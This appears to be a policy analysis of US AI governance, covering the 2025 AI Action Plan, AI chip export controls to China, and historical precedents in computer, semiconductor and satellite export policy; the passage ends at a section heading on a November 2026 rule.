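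Testing models before release could reduce this conflict. Under the Plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would work with developers to examine the most advanced models for security risks. The Plan does not specify what should happen if CAISI finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer still wants to publish it. It states that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer".

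Officials were willing to impose requirements on purchases of synthetic DNA. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The government could easily apply this rule by making it a condition of its grants. Most companies that develop advanced AI models do not depend on such grants, so a similar rule for them would need another source of authority.

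The Plan told CAISI to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, but it did not call for publishing the security evaluations of American models. Secrecy may make sense for a test that reveals how to make a weapon, but it also spares American companies embarrassment.

The Plan could be a coherent strategy of selling to friends, denying enemies and testing for dangers to both, or it could be a compromise between offices that wanted different things. The first reading fits chips fairly well. It fits open models less well, because friends and enemies alike can download a published model.

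### Scoring the documents

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policies to estimate how much weight they give to national security, safety, industrial policy, antitrust, and civil and human rights. Industrial policy is the closest of these to the commercial rationale.

The researchers first broke each subject into six or seven weighted items. For national security, military uses and protection of critical infrastructure count for 20 percent each, and four other items, including export controls, count for 15 percent each. The researchers then cut each document into overlapping passages of 200 words. They used a language model to convert the passages and item definitions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which let them calculate how similar each passage was to each item. For each item, they kept the score of the most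 similar passage. They then multiplied these scores by the weights and added them to get a result from 0 to 100.

The Plan's section on enforcing chip controls scored 66.87 on export controls and 49.84 on critical infrastructure. Its weighted national security score was 55.29.

| Section of the Action Plan | National security | Industrial policy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing chip controls | 55.29 | 51.51 | 43.99 |
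| Evaluating security risks in advanced models | 53.60 | 43.22 | 46.15 |
| Exporting American AI | 50.50 | 47.67 | 38.52 |
| Removing red tape | 44.36 | 45.25 | 41.71 |
| Encouraging open models | 39.92 | 46.92 | 34.81 |

The researchers classified seven sections of the Plan as safety policy, and all seven scored higher on national security than on safety. This is partly because both subjects include cybersecurity. But the same overlap affected the other 13 documents they classified as safety policy, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Those documents averaged 53.8 on national security and 55.2 on safety, compared with 56.1 and 47.9 for the Plan's seven sections. The Plan therefore seems to discuss safety in unusually military and strategic terms.

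Smaller differences between scores are less reliable. The export section scored higher on national security than on industrial policy, although it is about winning customers. It scored a high 61.88 on the global competitiveness item, but that item makes up only 10 percent of the industrial policy score. If the weight were 30 percent and the other weights shrank in proportion, the section would score 50.8 on industrial policy and the order would reverse. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are judgments and invite users to change them.

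The scores also show only which subjects a text discusses, not whether it supports or opposes them. The section on removing red tape scored highest on antitrust, at 45.84, probably because it mentions the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. In that section, officials told the commission to review past investigations and drop theories that burden AI companies. Order 14365, which Trump aimed at state AI laws, scored higher on civil and human rights than on any other subject.

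The published figures also appear to contain errors. A bill on chip exports, a rule on model weights and a bill on remote access to computing have identical scores on all six national security items, but different totals. However, the Plan's national security score for chip enforcement and its industrial policy score for exports are consistent with their published components.

The researchers also asked six commercial AI models to score some of the same documents. For a July 2025 order promoting exports of American AI, every model scored industrial policy above national security, which matched the instrument's result. But the gap between the two scores was less than two points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and nearly 24 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order seems to have served both purposes, probably commerce more than security, but the scores don't establish by how much.

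### European and Chinese alternatives

The United States could have combined reasons and measures differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares official texts from the United States, the EU and China published between 2023 and 2025. The researchers moved a 15-word window through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together more often than expected by chance. A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means that two terms always appear together.

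In the European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.517). The researchers connect this with EU product law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product meets the rules before they sell it. In the Chinese texts, the closest term was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation". In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability", which suggests that American officials saw safety as a matter of how well a system works.

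The American result is weak. The window seems to move one word at a time, so each use of a word is counted in 15 windows. "Robustness" is counted in exactly 15, so it probably appeared only once in the American collection. By the same calculation, "health" appeared about 65 times in the European texts and "stability" about nine times in the Chinese ones. The American collection also includes Biden's Order 14110, and some of the collection's most prominent terms, such as privacy and employment, are closer to Biden's principles than to Trump's. The study is therefore a poor guide to current American policy.

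The EU also wants its companies to succeed in AI. Carvão and colleagues scored its AI Continent Action Plan at 52.93 on industrial policy and 47.05 on national security. Yet the EU has binding rules on testing, so a commercial rationale does not prevent a government from adopting such rules. European officials could argue that common rules help companies sell across the EU.

China's documents mix growth with state control. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and that the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. This emphasis on economic growth has not stopped Chinese officials from requiring companies to register and evaluate some AI services, because they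 also want to control what those services tell the public.

### Where the race language came from

American companies and investors were describing a race with China well before Trump made dominance official policy. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

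The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplied data and services for AI and had military contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Two days later Trump signed the order on AI dominance. The timing is weak evidence that the advertisement influenced the order, since officials had probably begun drafting it earlier. Trump's officials also used "dominance" for other subjects, as in the National Energy Dominance Council, so they did not need an AI company to suggest the word.

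The consultation that the White House held before writing the Action Plan provides better evidence. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every proposal. The company used competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, adopting more AI in government and loosening copyright limits on training data. The Plan supports the first two but contains no recommendation on copyright.

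This mixed record gives little support to the claim that OpenAI wrote the policy. OpenAI may have influenced the sections on data centres and government adoption, but the administration already wanted to cut environmental rules and build more power stations. The consultation also received more than 10,000 comments, and many other companies would have asked for the same things. A stronger test would be to look for an unusual proposal or phrase that appeared first in one submission and then in the Plan.

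Personal connections may have mattered more than written comments. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sacks was a technology investor. Transformer also describes a network behind Biden's chip controls, including officials who had worked at a Georgetown research centre with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which favours strict controls, and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Both administrations therefore drew on people who already had a view of the race, though the two groups disagreed about chip exports.

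Companies repeated the language once it became official. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes a group of smaller technology companies praising Trump for countering "China's growing influence" and for policies that "empower innovation". Industry groups had good reason to accept the security argument when it came with less regulation. Their praise shows that the Plan suited them, but because it came after the Plan's release, it doesn't show that they influenced it.

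### Whether officials believe it

Many officials probably do believe the country is in a dangerous race. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Such conversations are better evidence of belief than speeches because officials speak more freely when they won't be named, though they may still want to influence coverage.

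Biden's chip controls reduced the sales of powerful American companies, and Nvidia opposed them. Officials who used China only as an excuse to help business would have had little reason to adopt the controls.

The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One of them worked for Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, and investors may benefit when the public believes AI spending is urgent. Agreement among people with similar interests is weaker evidence than agreement among people who would lose from the policy.

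Lobbying can matter even when an official is sincere, because he can believe a mistaken claim that he first heard from a company with something to sell. Sincerity also affects what might change the policy. An official who believes in the race might respond to evidence about China's intentions or the cost of testing, while one who uses the race as an excuse would probably look for another excuse.

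The wording can also have unintended effects. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China. If that is right, the language helps to produce the reckless competitor that American officials fear. One participant's remark is weak evidence, though, and China has kept its own controls on AI services.

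### What officials then did

Experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed warned that a policy's effect depends on many years of funding and enforcement as well as on its text. The Action Plan's effect is especially uncertain because the plan consists of recommendations to agencies. Telling CAISI to evaluate advanced models does not give it staff or require any company to provide a model.

Officials can also depart from their own strategy documents. In July 2025, America's AI Action Plan said that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" on AI that did not unduly restrict innovation. Five months later, Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. His defenders could say that the laws he had in mind were not prudent, but the Plan never defined the word.

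The same month, Trump allowed the H200 sales to China. The Plan had called for denying adversaries advanced computing, but Sacks, who had signed its introduction, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Supporters could also point out that the H200 was not Nvidia's newest design. Both denying China the chips and selling them were compatible with the stated aim of dominance, so a reader of the Plan in July could not have known which Trump would choose in December.

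## Semiconductors, computers and satellites: the debates before AI

American officials argued over whether to sell or withhold advanced technology long before AI. Computers, memory chips and satellites all had military uses and large commercial markets, and in each case the government later loosened or ended some of the measures it had adopted for security. How soon it did so depended largely on whether buyers could find a substitute and who had the authority to change the rule.

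### Computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to Communist countries through CoCom, a coordinating committee of Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. In the mid-1970s, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied whether these restrictions protected the American lead. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, and its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report.

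Bucy's group concluded that officials should restrict exports of design and manufacturing knowledge but allow exports of most finished products. The exceptions were products of direct military significance and "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that a production line cannot do without. The group thought engineers could rarely work out how to make a product by taking it apart. Four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, rated how effectively 17 methods transferred technology between countries. All four gave the highest rating to building a complete factory for the buyer, licences that came with extensive teaching, and joint ventures, and the lowest to trade exhibits and products sold without maintenance data.

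The task force also explained why a technological lead shrinks. The leading country has to discover each improvement itself, while a follower makes its own discoveries and also picks up whatever has become widely known. Controls cannot stop this when both countries are on the same path. The task force therefore advised officials to refuse anything that contained a breakthrough and, for ordinary improvements, to compare what the buyer would gain immediately with what it would soon have anyway.

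Exporters could sell some computers to Communist countries if the buyer promised to use them for civilian work and the seller monitored their use. Bucy's group had little faith in such promises, since a computer can do many jobs and a seller has little reason to report its own customer. Computers also complicated the group's main conclusion. The group conceded that a large installation trains programmers who can later do military work, so selling the product passes on some know-how.

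The advice suited American manufacturers, because fewer controls on products would have made sales easier. Executives from Texas Instruments, General Electric and McDonnell Douglas helped to write it. The advice would also have cost some companies money. The task force complained that certain firms sold know-how for large cash payments even though their competitors considered it proprietary. Manufacturers worried about those firms had a commercial reason to want the security rule.

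By the 1990s officials were controlling computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *Export Controls* (2000), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how President Bill Clinton's administration sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996. Buyers in the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, while those in the fourth, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy practically nothing. In the third tier, whose 50 countries included China, Russia, India and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence only for machines faster than 7,000 MTOPS, but military buyers needed one from 2,000 MTOPS.

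The limit rose steeply over the next six years. In 2000 officials also merged the civilian and military limits, ending a distinction that had depended on knowing how the buyer would use the machine.

| Date | Speed above which a sale to China needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
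| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last two figures come from GAO (2002). Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit increased 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, as officials tried to keep up with ordinary computers. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Under the 1996 rules, an office in Beijing would have needed a licence for many of them.

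A fixed limit becomes outdated because computer speeds grow exponentially. If ordinary machines double in speed every *d* months, and the limit is *r* times their present speed, they will reach it in *d* × log₂(*r*) months. For example, if the limit is eight times the speed of an ordinary machine and speeds double every 18 months, ordinary machines will reach it after three doublings, or four and a half years. Doubling the limit would add only another 18 months.

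Buyers did not have to wait, because they could link slower machines into a cluster. In the example above, eight linked computers would reach the limit on the first day, at least in theoretical speed. GAO reported that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, while the new limit for a single machine was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India. GAO concluded that a system for controlling individual machines was "ineffective". Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

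Clinton's officials defended the higher limits in the Federal Register (2000), calling 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers of that speed were so widely available. GAO accepted that technology had overtaken the old limits but criticised the president for justifying the new ones without explaining how particular military uses at those speeds would affect American security.

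Exporters argued that foreign competitors would make the sales if they did not. But GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* said that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competition in the third tier, and that American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market. The argument about clusters was much stronger, because anyone could buy uncontrolled American computers and connect them, whether or not a foreign rival existed.

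Raising the limit in step with the market also left the purpose of the control unclear. A moving limit made sense if the aim was to keep the United States a few years ahead, but if the aim was to keep a foreign government from doing a particular calculation, the control became useless once the limit passed the speed that calculation required. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules and that commercial computers were already good enough to design such weapons. Faster machines mattered for more sophisticated designs and for countries that already had data from nuclear tests.

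Congress was more reluctant than the president to relax the controls on computer exports. In 1997 it had required exporters to notify the government of certain computer sales, and the president to justify each change in the limits. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep these requirements. By then they covered very few sales. In fiscal year 2005 the Department of Commerce approved 13 licence applications for computers in the main controlled category, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, and refused none for the third tier. Officials replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed the following year.

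### Memory chips and Sematech

The computer rules restricted American sales, whereas the semiconductor industry of the 1980s wanted help against Japanese competitors. According to the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), American firms that sold chips to others went from holding nearly 100 percent of the world market for dynamic random-access memory chips to less than 5 percent in slightly over a decade. Their share of the whole chip market fell from nearly 60 percent in 1975 to an estimated 45 percent in 1986.

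A task force under Norman Augustine argued that this commercial loss was also a military problem. It reasoned that American forces rely on superior technology to win, that this technology depends on electronics, and that electronics depend on semiconductors. Companies stay ahead in semiconductors by manufacturing in high volume, and only the commercial market buys enough chips to support that. If American companies lost that market, the Pentagon would soon rely on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips.

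The task force needed this chain of reasoning because the Pentagon bought less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors by value and about 3 percent by quantity, so its own orders could not keep the industry healthy. The task force's link between high-volume production and technical leadership was open to challenge, because its own members thought American companies were arguably still ahead in chip design and in specialised chips sold in small numbers, including some the military needed. They also described existing dependence on foreign chips as modest and said buying abroad was not a critical problem as long as American producers could step in quickly.

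The task force asked the Pentagon to spend about $200 million a year for five years on a consortium that would develop manufacturing methods for the whole industry. Augustine anticipated the objection that this was commercial aid. He wrote that it would be "unfortunate" if the Pentagon withheld support because the money would also make chip companies more competitive.

Webre (1987) assessed the plan in a Congressional Budget Office report, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*. The Sematech consortium expected to spend $1.5 billion over six years, including about $600 million from the federal government. Webre identified three possible public benefits: national security, the spread of new methods within the chip industry, and gains to the wider economy. He judged the security benefit less direct and immediate than the economic ones. Companies tend to neglect manufacturing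 research because competitors can easily copy the results, so federal money could fill a gap.

The economic case was therefore the stronger one, but the money came through defence. Congress set up Sematech's advisory council in a defence authorisation act, and the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described the consortium as made up of 14 chipmakers and the Department of Defense. Webre's account suggests why. The government normally let markets decide which industries grew, so anyone who wanted a subsidy had to show why the chip industry was different. The Pentagon's needs gave them a reason that members of Congress could accept without endorsing subsidies in general.

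The federal subsidy for Sematech was justified by an emergency, and it ended without a fight once the emergency had passed. By 1992 American producers seemed to have stopped losing market share, but GAO's *Federal Research* found it unclear how much credit Sematech deserved. The Pentagon was already proposing to end the earmarked funding. Sematech's board decided in 1994 to decline federal money after fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

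### Fairchild and the foreign-investment law

While the industry was lobbying for Sematech, Japan's Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, the struggling California firm whose former employees had founded Intel and other chipmakers. The two companies announced the $200 million deal in October 1986. The government had no practical legal means of blocking the deal, although people often say that it did so. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) reconstructs what happened.

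Pentagon lawyers looked for grounds to stop the sale and found none that applied. Defence contractors bought 35 to 45 percent of Fairchild's output, but it was not the sole supplier to any of them and did not work directly on any classified projects. It also already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled Schlumberger, which had bought it in 1979 without opposition. One official called the security issue "a red herring".

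Opponents of a merger between Fairchild and Fujitsu had one specific security concern. The National Security Agency relied on supercomputers made by Cray, which bought essential chips from both companies. After the merger, Cray would have depended on a company that also made competing supercomputers.

The dispute went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which could then only investigate and advise. Michael Smith, the deputy trade representative, argued that economic security was as vital as bombers and missiles. He asked the president's national security adviser to take an interest, and officials from the National Security Council and several other bodies joined the committee. But the council's representatives sided with the Treasury and the State Department against intervention, and the Pentagon was divided. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defence, thought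 Fujitsu might bring technology the American military could use.

Opponents had more success with delay. They raised objections that prolonged the Justice Department's antitrust review, although one admitted he didn't think there was an antitrust problem. In March 1987 the commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, attacked the sale in front of reporters, and Fujitsu withdrew five days later. National Semiconductor, an American rival whose chief executive had criticised the deal, then bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered. A competitor thus benefited most, which fits the view that interests drive policy, though Baldrige and Smith had their own reasons for opposing Japanese trade practices.

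Senator James Exon wanted to give the president the legal power to block foreign takeovers, which officials had lacked. According to *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (Institute for International Economics, 2006), his original bill would have let the president block takeovers that threatened national security or "essential commerce", after considering effects such as unemployment and the welfare of particular industries. Baldrige, who had just fought the Fairchild sale, opposed these economic provisions because he feared they would discourage foreign investors.

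The Senate Commerce Committee tried a compromise that covered only essential commerce "which affects national security". President Ronald Reagan's administration still threatened to veto the entire trade act that contained it. The version Congress passed in 1988 mentioned neither essential commerce nor economic welfare. The stated reason visibly affected the law, since the power to block a takeover was acceptable on security grounds but not on commercial ones.

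However, the law did not define national security. The committee later rejected every definition the public proposed, arguing that a definition might limit the president's authority. Officials could therefore examine deals in telecommunications, energy and transport as well as weapons. They used the power sparingly at first. By 1991 the committee had reviewed more than 500 transactions and recommended blocking one. In the following years, members of Congress repeatedly tried and failed to put economic criteria back into the law.

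### Satellites

According to Hoffner (2020) in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the government treated commercial satellites as weapons from 1976. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a State Department license to export anything on a list of munitions. In 1996 Clinton moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. American companies could then work more easily with foreign customers, though launching a satellite on a Chinese rocket still required a presidential waiver.

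A scandal soon undid the change. Chinese rockets failed in 1995 with a Hughes satellite and in 1996 with Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurer refused to cover more launches until the Chinese explained the Intelsat failure. Experts from Loral, Hughes and other companies joined the review, but no American official took part. The American government later fined Loral and Hughes heavily over allegations that they had helped China find the causes of the failures, because that knowledge might also improve China's ballistic missiles.

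The remedy did not closely match the companies' violations, which mostly concerned information about the rocket that the satellite licences had never covered. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite rules, and in 1998 Congress returned satellites to the munitions list. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, dates the transfer to 15 March 1999. The Cox report reinforced a decision that Congress had already made. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox unanimously approved the secret report in December 1998, concluding that China's acquisitions of American technology had harmed national security, and published a declassified version only in May 1999.

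The new rules affected people who had nothing to do with China's missiles. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Stanford University dropped a plan to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket because the university would have had to register as an arms exporter.

Industry groups blamed the rules for a fall in American market share, but the estimates vary widely.

| Source of estimate | American share before | American share after |
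|---|---|---|
| Air Force study of 2007, reported by Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (by 2008) |

The starting points differ by 20 percentage points, nearly as much as the fall the Air Force study found, so the studies probably measured different markets. Estimates of lost sales are smaller than the market shares might suggest. In the Air Force survey, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to 17 percent of American foreign sales of space products but only about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss of satellite manufacturing revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. Both figures came from companies that wanted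 looser rules.

Hoffner disputes that the export rules were the main cause. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. He points instead to the collapse of telecommunications companies around 2001, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. He also notes that statisticians record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. Many of the satellites counted in the supposedly good years of 1996 to 1998 had therefore been ordered under the munitions rules.

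Hoffner's argument about the telecommunications collapse is incomplete. A worldwide fall in orders would reduce the American share of sales only if American manufacturers relied more heavily on the customers that failed. The recovery is better evidence, because it happened without a change in the rules. He also questions how much harm came from "ITAR-free" satellites, which European companies advertised as containing no American parts. By 2013 their manufacturer had abandoned them, and investigators found that the most profitable model had contained American components all along. The Space Review takes a middle position, attributing a significant part of the decline to the rules. It reports that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the rules since 1999.

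The Pentagon supported the relaxation. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, complained in 2010 that the rules drove customers, scientists and engineers overseas, and sponsored a wider reform of export controls. Congress authorised the move back to Commerce in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and it took effect in November 2014. Hoffner thinks shrinking military budgets and a booming commercial market also encouraged officials to help the industry. Congress's one condition was that the embargo on China remain. American companies could sell satellites more easily to Europe, but no American component could go to China, even inside a foreign satellite.

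### Control the exports or run faster

*Trading with the enemy* (Meijer, 2016), a history of American export controls on China, describes two camps. "Control hawks" wanted broad restrictions to keep China from catching up. The "run faster" camp thought that the United States could no longer stop much technology from spreading, and that it should stay ahead by innovating faster and guard only a few critical items. Exports helped this approach because the revenue paid for research.

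Both camps could claim to be protecting national security. The difference between them explains how the Pentagon could support controls in one decade and looser rules in another without changing its stated purpose. It is also evidence against a simple link between citing national security and favoring restrictions.

The idea of staying ahead by running faster predates the policies of the 1990s. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies argued that the West's lead depended on its own continued progress, on the exchange of technical information among Western scientists, and on healthy economies. Meijer, who drew on 170 interviews, attributes the later shift to the loss of American control over the spread of technology after the Cold War, which made more people reconsider the balance between security and trade. On this account, the argument had existed for years and prevailed when controls stopped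 working well.

The two camps disagree about facts as well as priorities. Running faster is better if a refused customer can get an equivalent product elsewhere and the lost revenue would have paid for research. Controls are better if the customer has no good alternative, or if the seller would have spent the money on something else. The computer case partly supports both camps. Foreign competitors took few sales from American companies, which favors controls, but clusters made the controls easy to avoid, which favors running faster.

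### What made a control last

Measures lasted longer when changing them required Congress's consent. Presidents could raise the limits on computer speed themselves, subject to a report, and did so repeatedly. Congress had put satellites back on the munitions list by statute, so the industry had to wait about 15 years for another statute to release them.

The embargo on selling satellites to China survived the reform partly because it was narrow. It closed only one market to companies, whereas the munitions rules had also hindered sales to allies. American supporters of exports could give up sales to China and still get most of what they wanted.

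The foreign-investment law has lasted longest, and Congress strengthened it in 2018. Officials apply it case by case, so it has no numerical limit that new technology can make obsolete. Its early record suggests it also survived because few people opposed a law that blocked only one deal in 500. The computer rules, too, remained in force when they were catching only 13 sales a year, so a control's survival is poor evidence that it works.

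Cooperation among allies was another weakness. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, finds that lists of controlled goods tended to grow, which weakened enforcement and encouraged partners to defect. CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and the study regards China as better at getting round controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* adds that the United States now often imposes controls alone and negotiates over them in trade deals. Allies have less reason to give up sales for security if Washington might later trade the same restriction for a commercial concession.

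AI chips, like the computers of the 1990s, can be linked together in large numbers, so limiting the speed of one chip does not by itself limit the speed of the whole system. Chipmaking machines resemble the keystone equipment that Bucy wanted to guard, since a country that cannot buy them must learn to build them.

Bucy's distinction between a product and the knowledge needed to make it fits AI models less well than it fit computers. Buying a computer did not give the buyer the ability to manufacture computers. Someone who downloads an open AI model can use it, copy it without limit and train it further, but still lacks the method and hardware that produced it. Releasing the model is as irreversible as the transfer of know-how that Bucy's group feared most.

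These cases are also weak guides to testing and state access because they concerned foreign buyers and owners. The disputes over encryption and satellite imagery, and the rules for passenger spaceflight, dealt more directly with what the government may require of American companies.

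## Controls on AI chips

American controls on AI chips have covered much the same kind of product since October 2022, mostly made by Nvidia, but the official reason for withholding or selling the chips has changed several times. Officials first sought the largest possible lead over China. By late 2025 President Trump was defending sales to China as a source of American jobs and government revenue, and in November 2026 his officials tightened the controls again on security grounds.

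### The largest possible lead

In the 1990s, officials raised the limits on computer exports as ordinary machines improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach, saying the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This implied a fixed limit, so that China would fall further behind each year as American chips improved.

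The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the idea into a rule the following month. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, goods for its supercomputers and much of the equipment for making chips. BIS later gave military reasons for the rule, including the use of AI in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance.

Officials restricted chips based on their total processing power and how quickly they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower connections, until officials rewrote the thresholds in October 2023. The new rules, which include the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), were still meant to prevent China from modernising its military. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters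 or parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were going to an office elsewhere.

The controls made hardware harder to get but did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained the state-of-the-art models DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that the rules allowed. Supporters of the controls can reply that the same companies would have done more with better chips.

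Biden's last chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applied worldwide. Issued in January, it gave trusted allies easy access to chips, refused adversaries and set quotas of computing power for most other countries. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying secure and responsible foreign buyers. The rationale was still security, but it now covered anyone who might misuse a model as well as the Chinese military.

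Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month Trump's Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie complain that the department did not discuss the weapons risks the framework was meant to reduce. The department promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months.

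### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

Trump's officials changed their minds within months about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because buyers might put the chips in a supercomputer there. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July officials promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

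If the H20 could have strengthened a Chinese military supercomputer in April, it could still do so in August, because Nvidia's agreement to give the government 15 percent of H20 revenue did not change what the chip could do. The arrangement makes more sense if officials thought the danger was small or had put the commercial rationale first. It also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. The government collected little in practice, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

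When Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put his decision into effect in January. The default had been to refuse a licence for the H200 or an equivalent chip, but officials would now judge each application separately.

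The conditions served both rationales. Exporters could ship China at most half the volume they shipped to American customers, which protected American buyers from shortages. For security, an independent American laboratory had to confirm what the chips could do. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters also had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

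By May 2026 BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but the Chinese government controlled purchases. In January it allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

The commercial case for selling chips to China is also a security argument. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, so switching to another supplier becomes expensive. Huawei loses customers and income it could spend on developing better chips, while Nvidia earns money for research. Washington could also threaten to cut off supplies later. The "run faster" camp made a similar argument earlier about satellites and computers.

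Security hawks reply that a chip gives its buyer computing power immediately, while dependence takes years to develop and the buyer's government can limit it. Reuters reported that Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI chips against its wish to encourage domestic ones. It could import enough to cover a shortage and still guarantee orders for Huawei. The threat to cut off supplies also becomes less credible if American officials rely on the revenue.

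The effect of selling American chips to China depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and domestic factories can make only 300,000. If the United States sells them 500,000, Chinese companies have 800,000 chips and Huawei loses no customers. If domestic factories could make 900,000, the same American sales would add only 100,000 chips to the total and could take 400,000 sales from Chinese chipmakers.

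Exports therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers most when they can meet most of the demand. American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep them from doing so, so the better these controls work, the weaker the case for selling chips to China. The example treats all chips as equal and ignores that developers used to Nvidia's software might stay with Nvidia even while Huawei sold every chip it made.

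### The November 2026 rule

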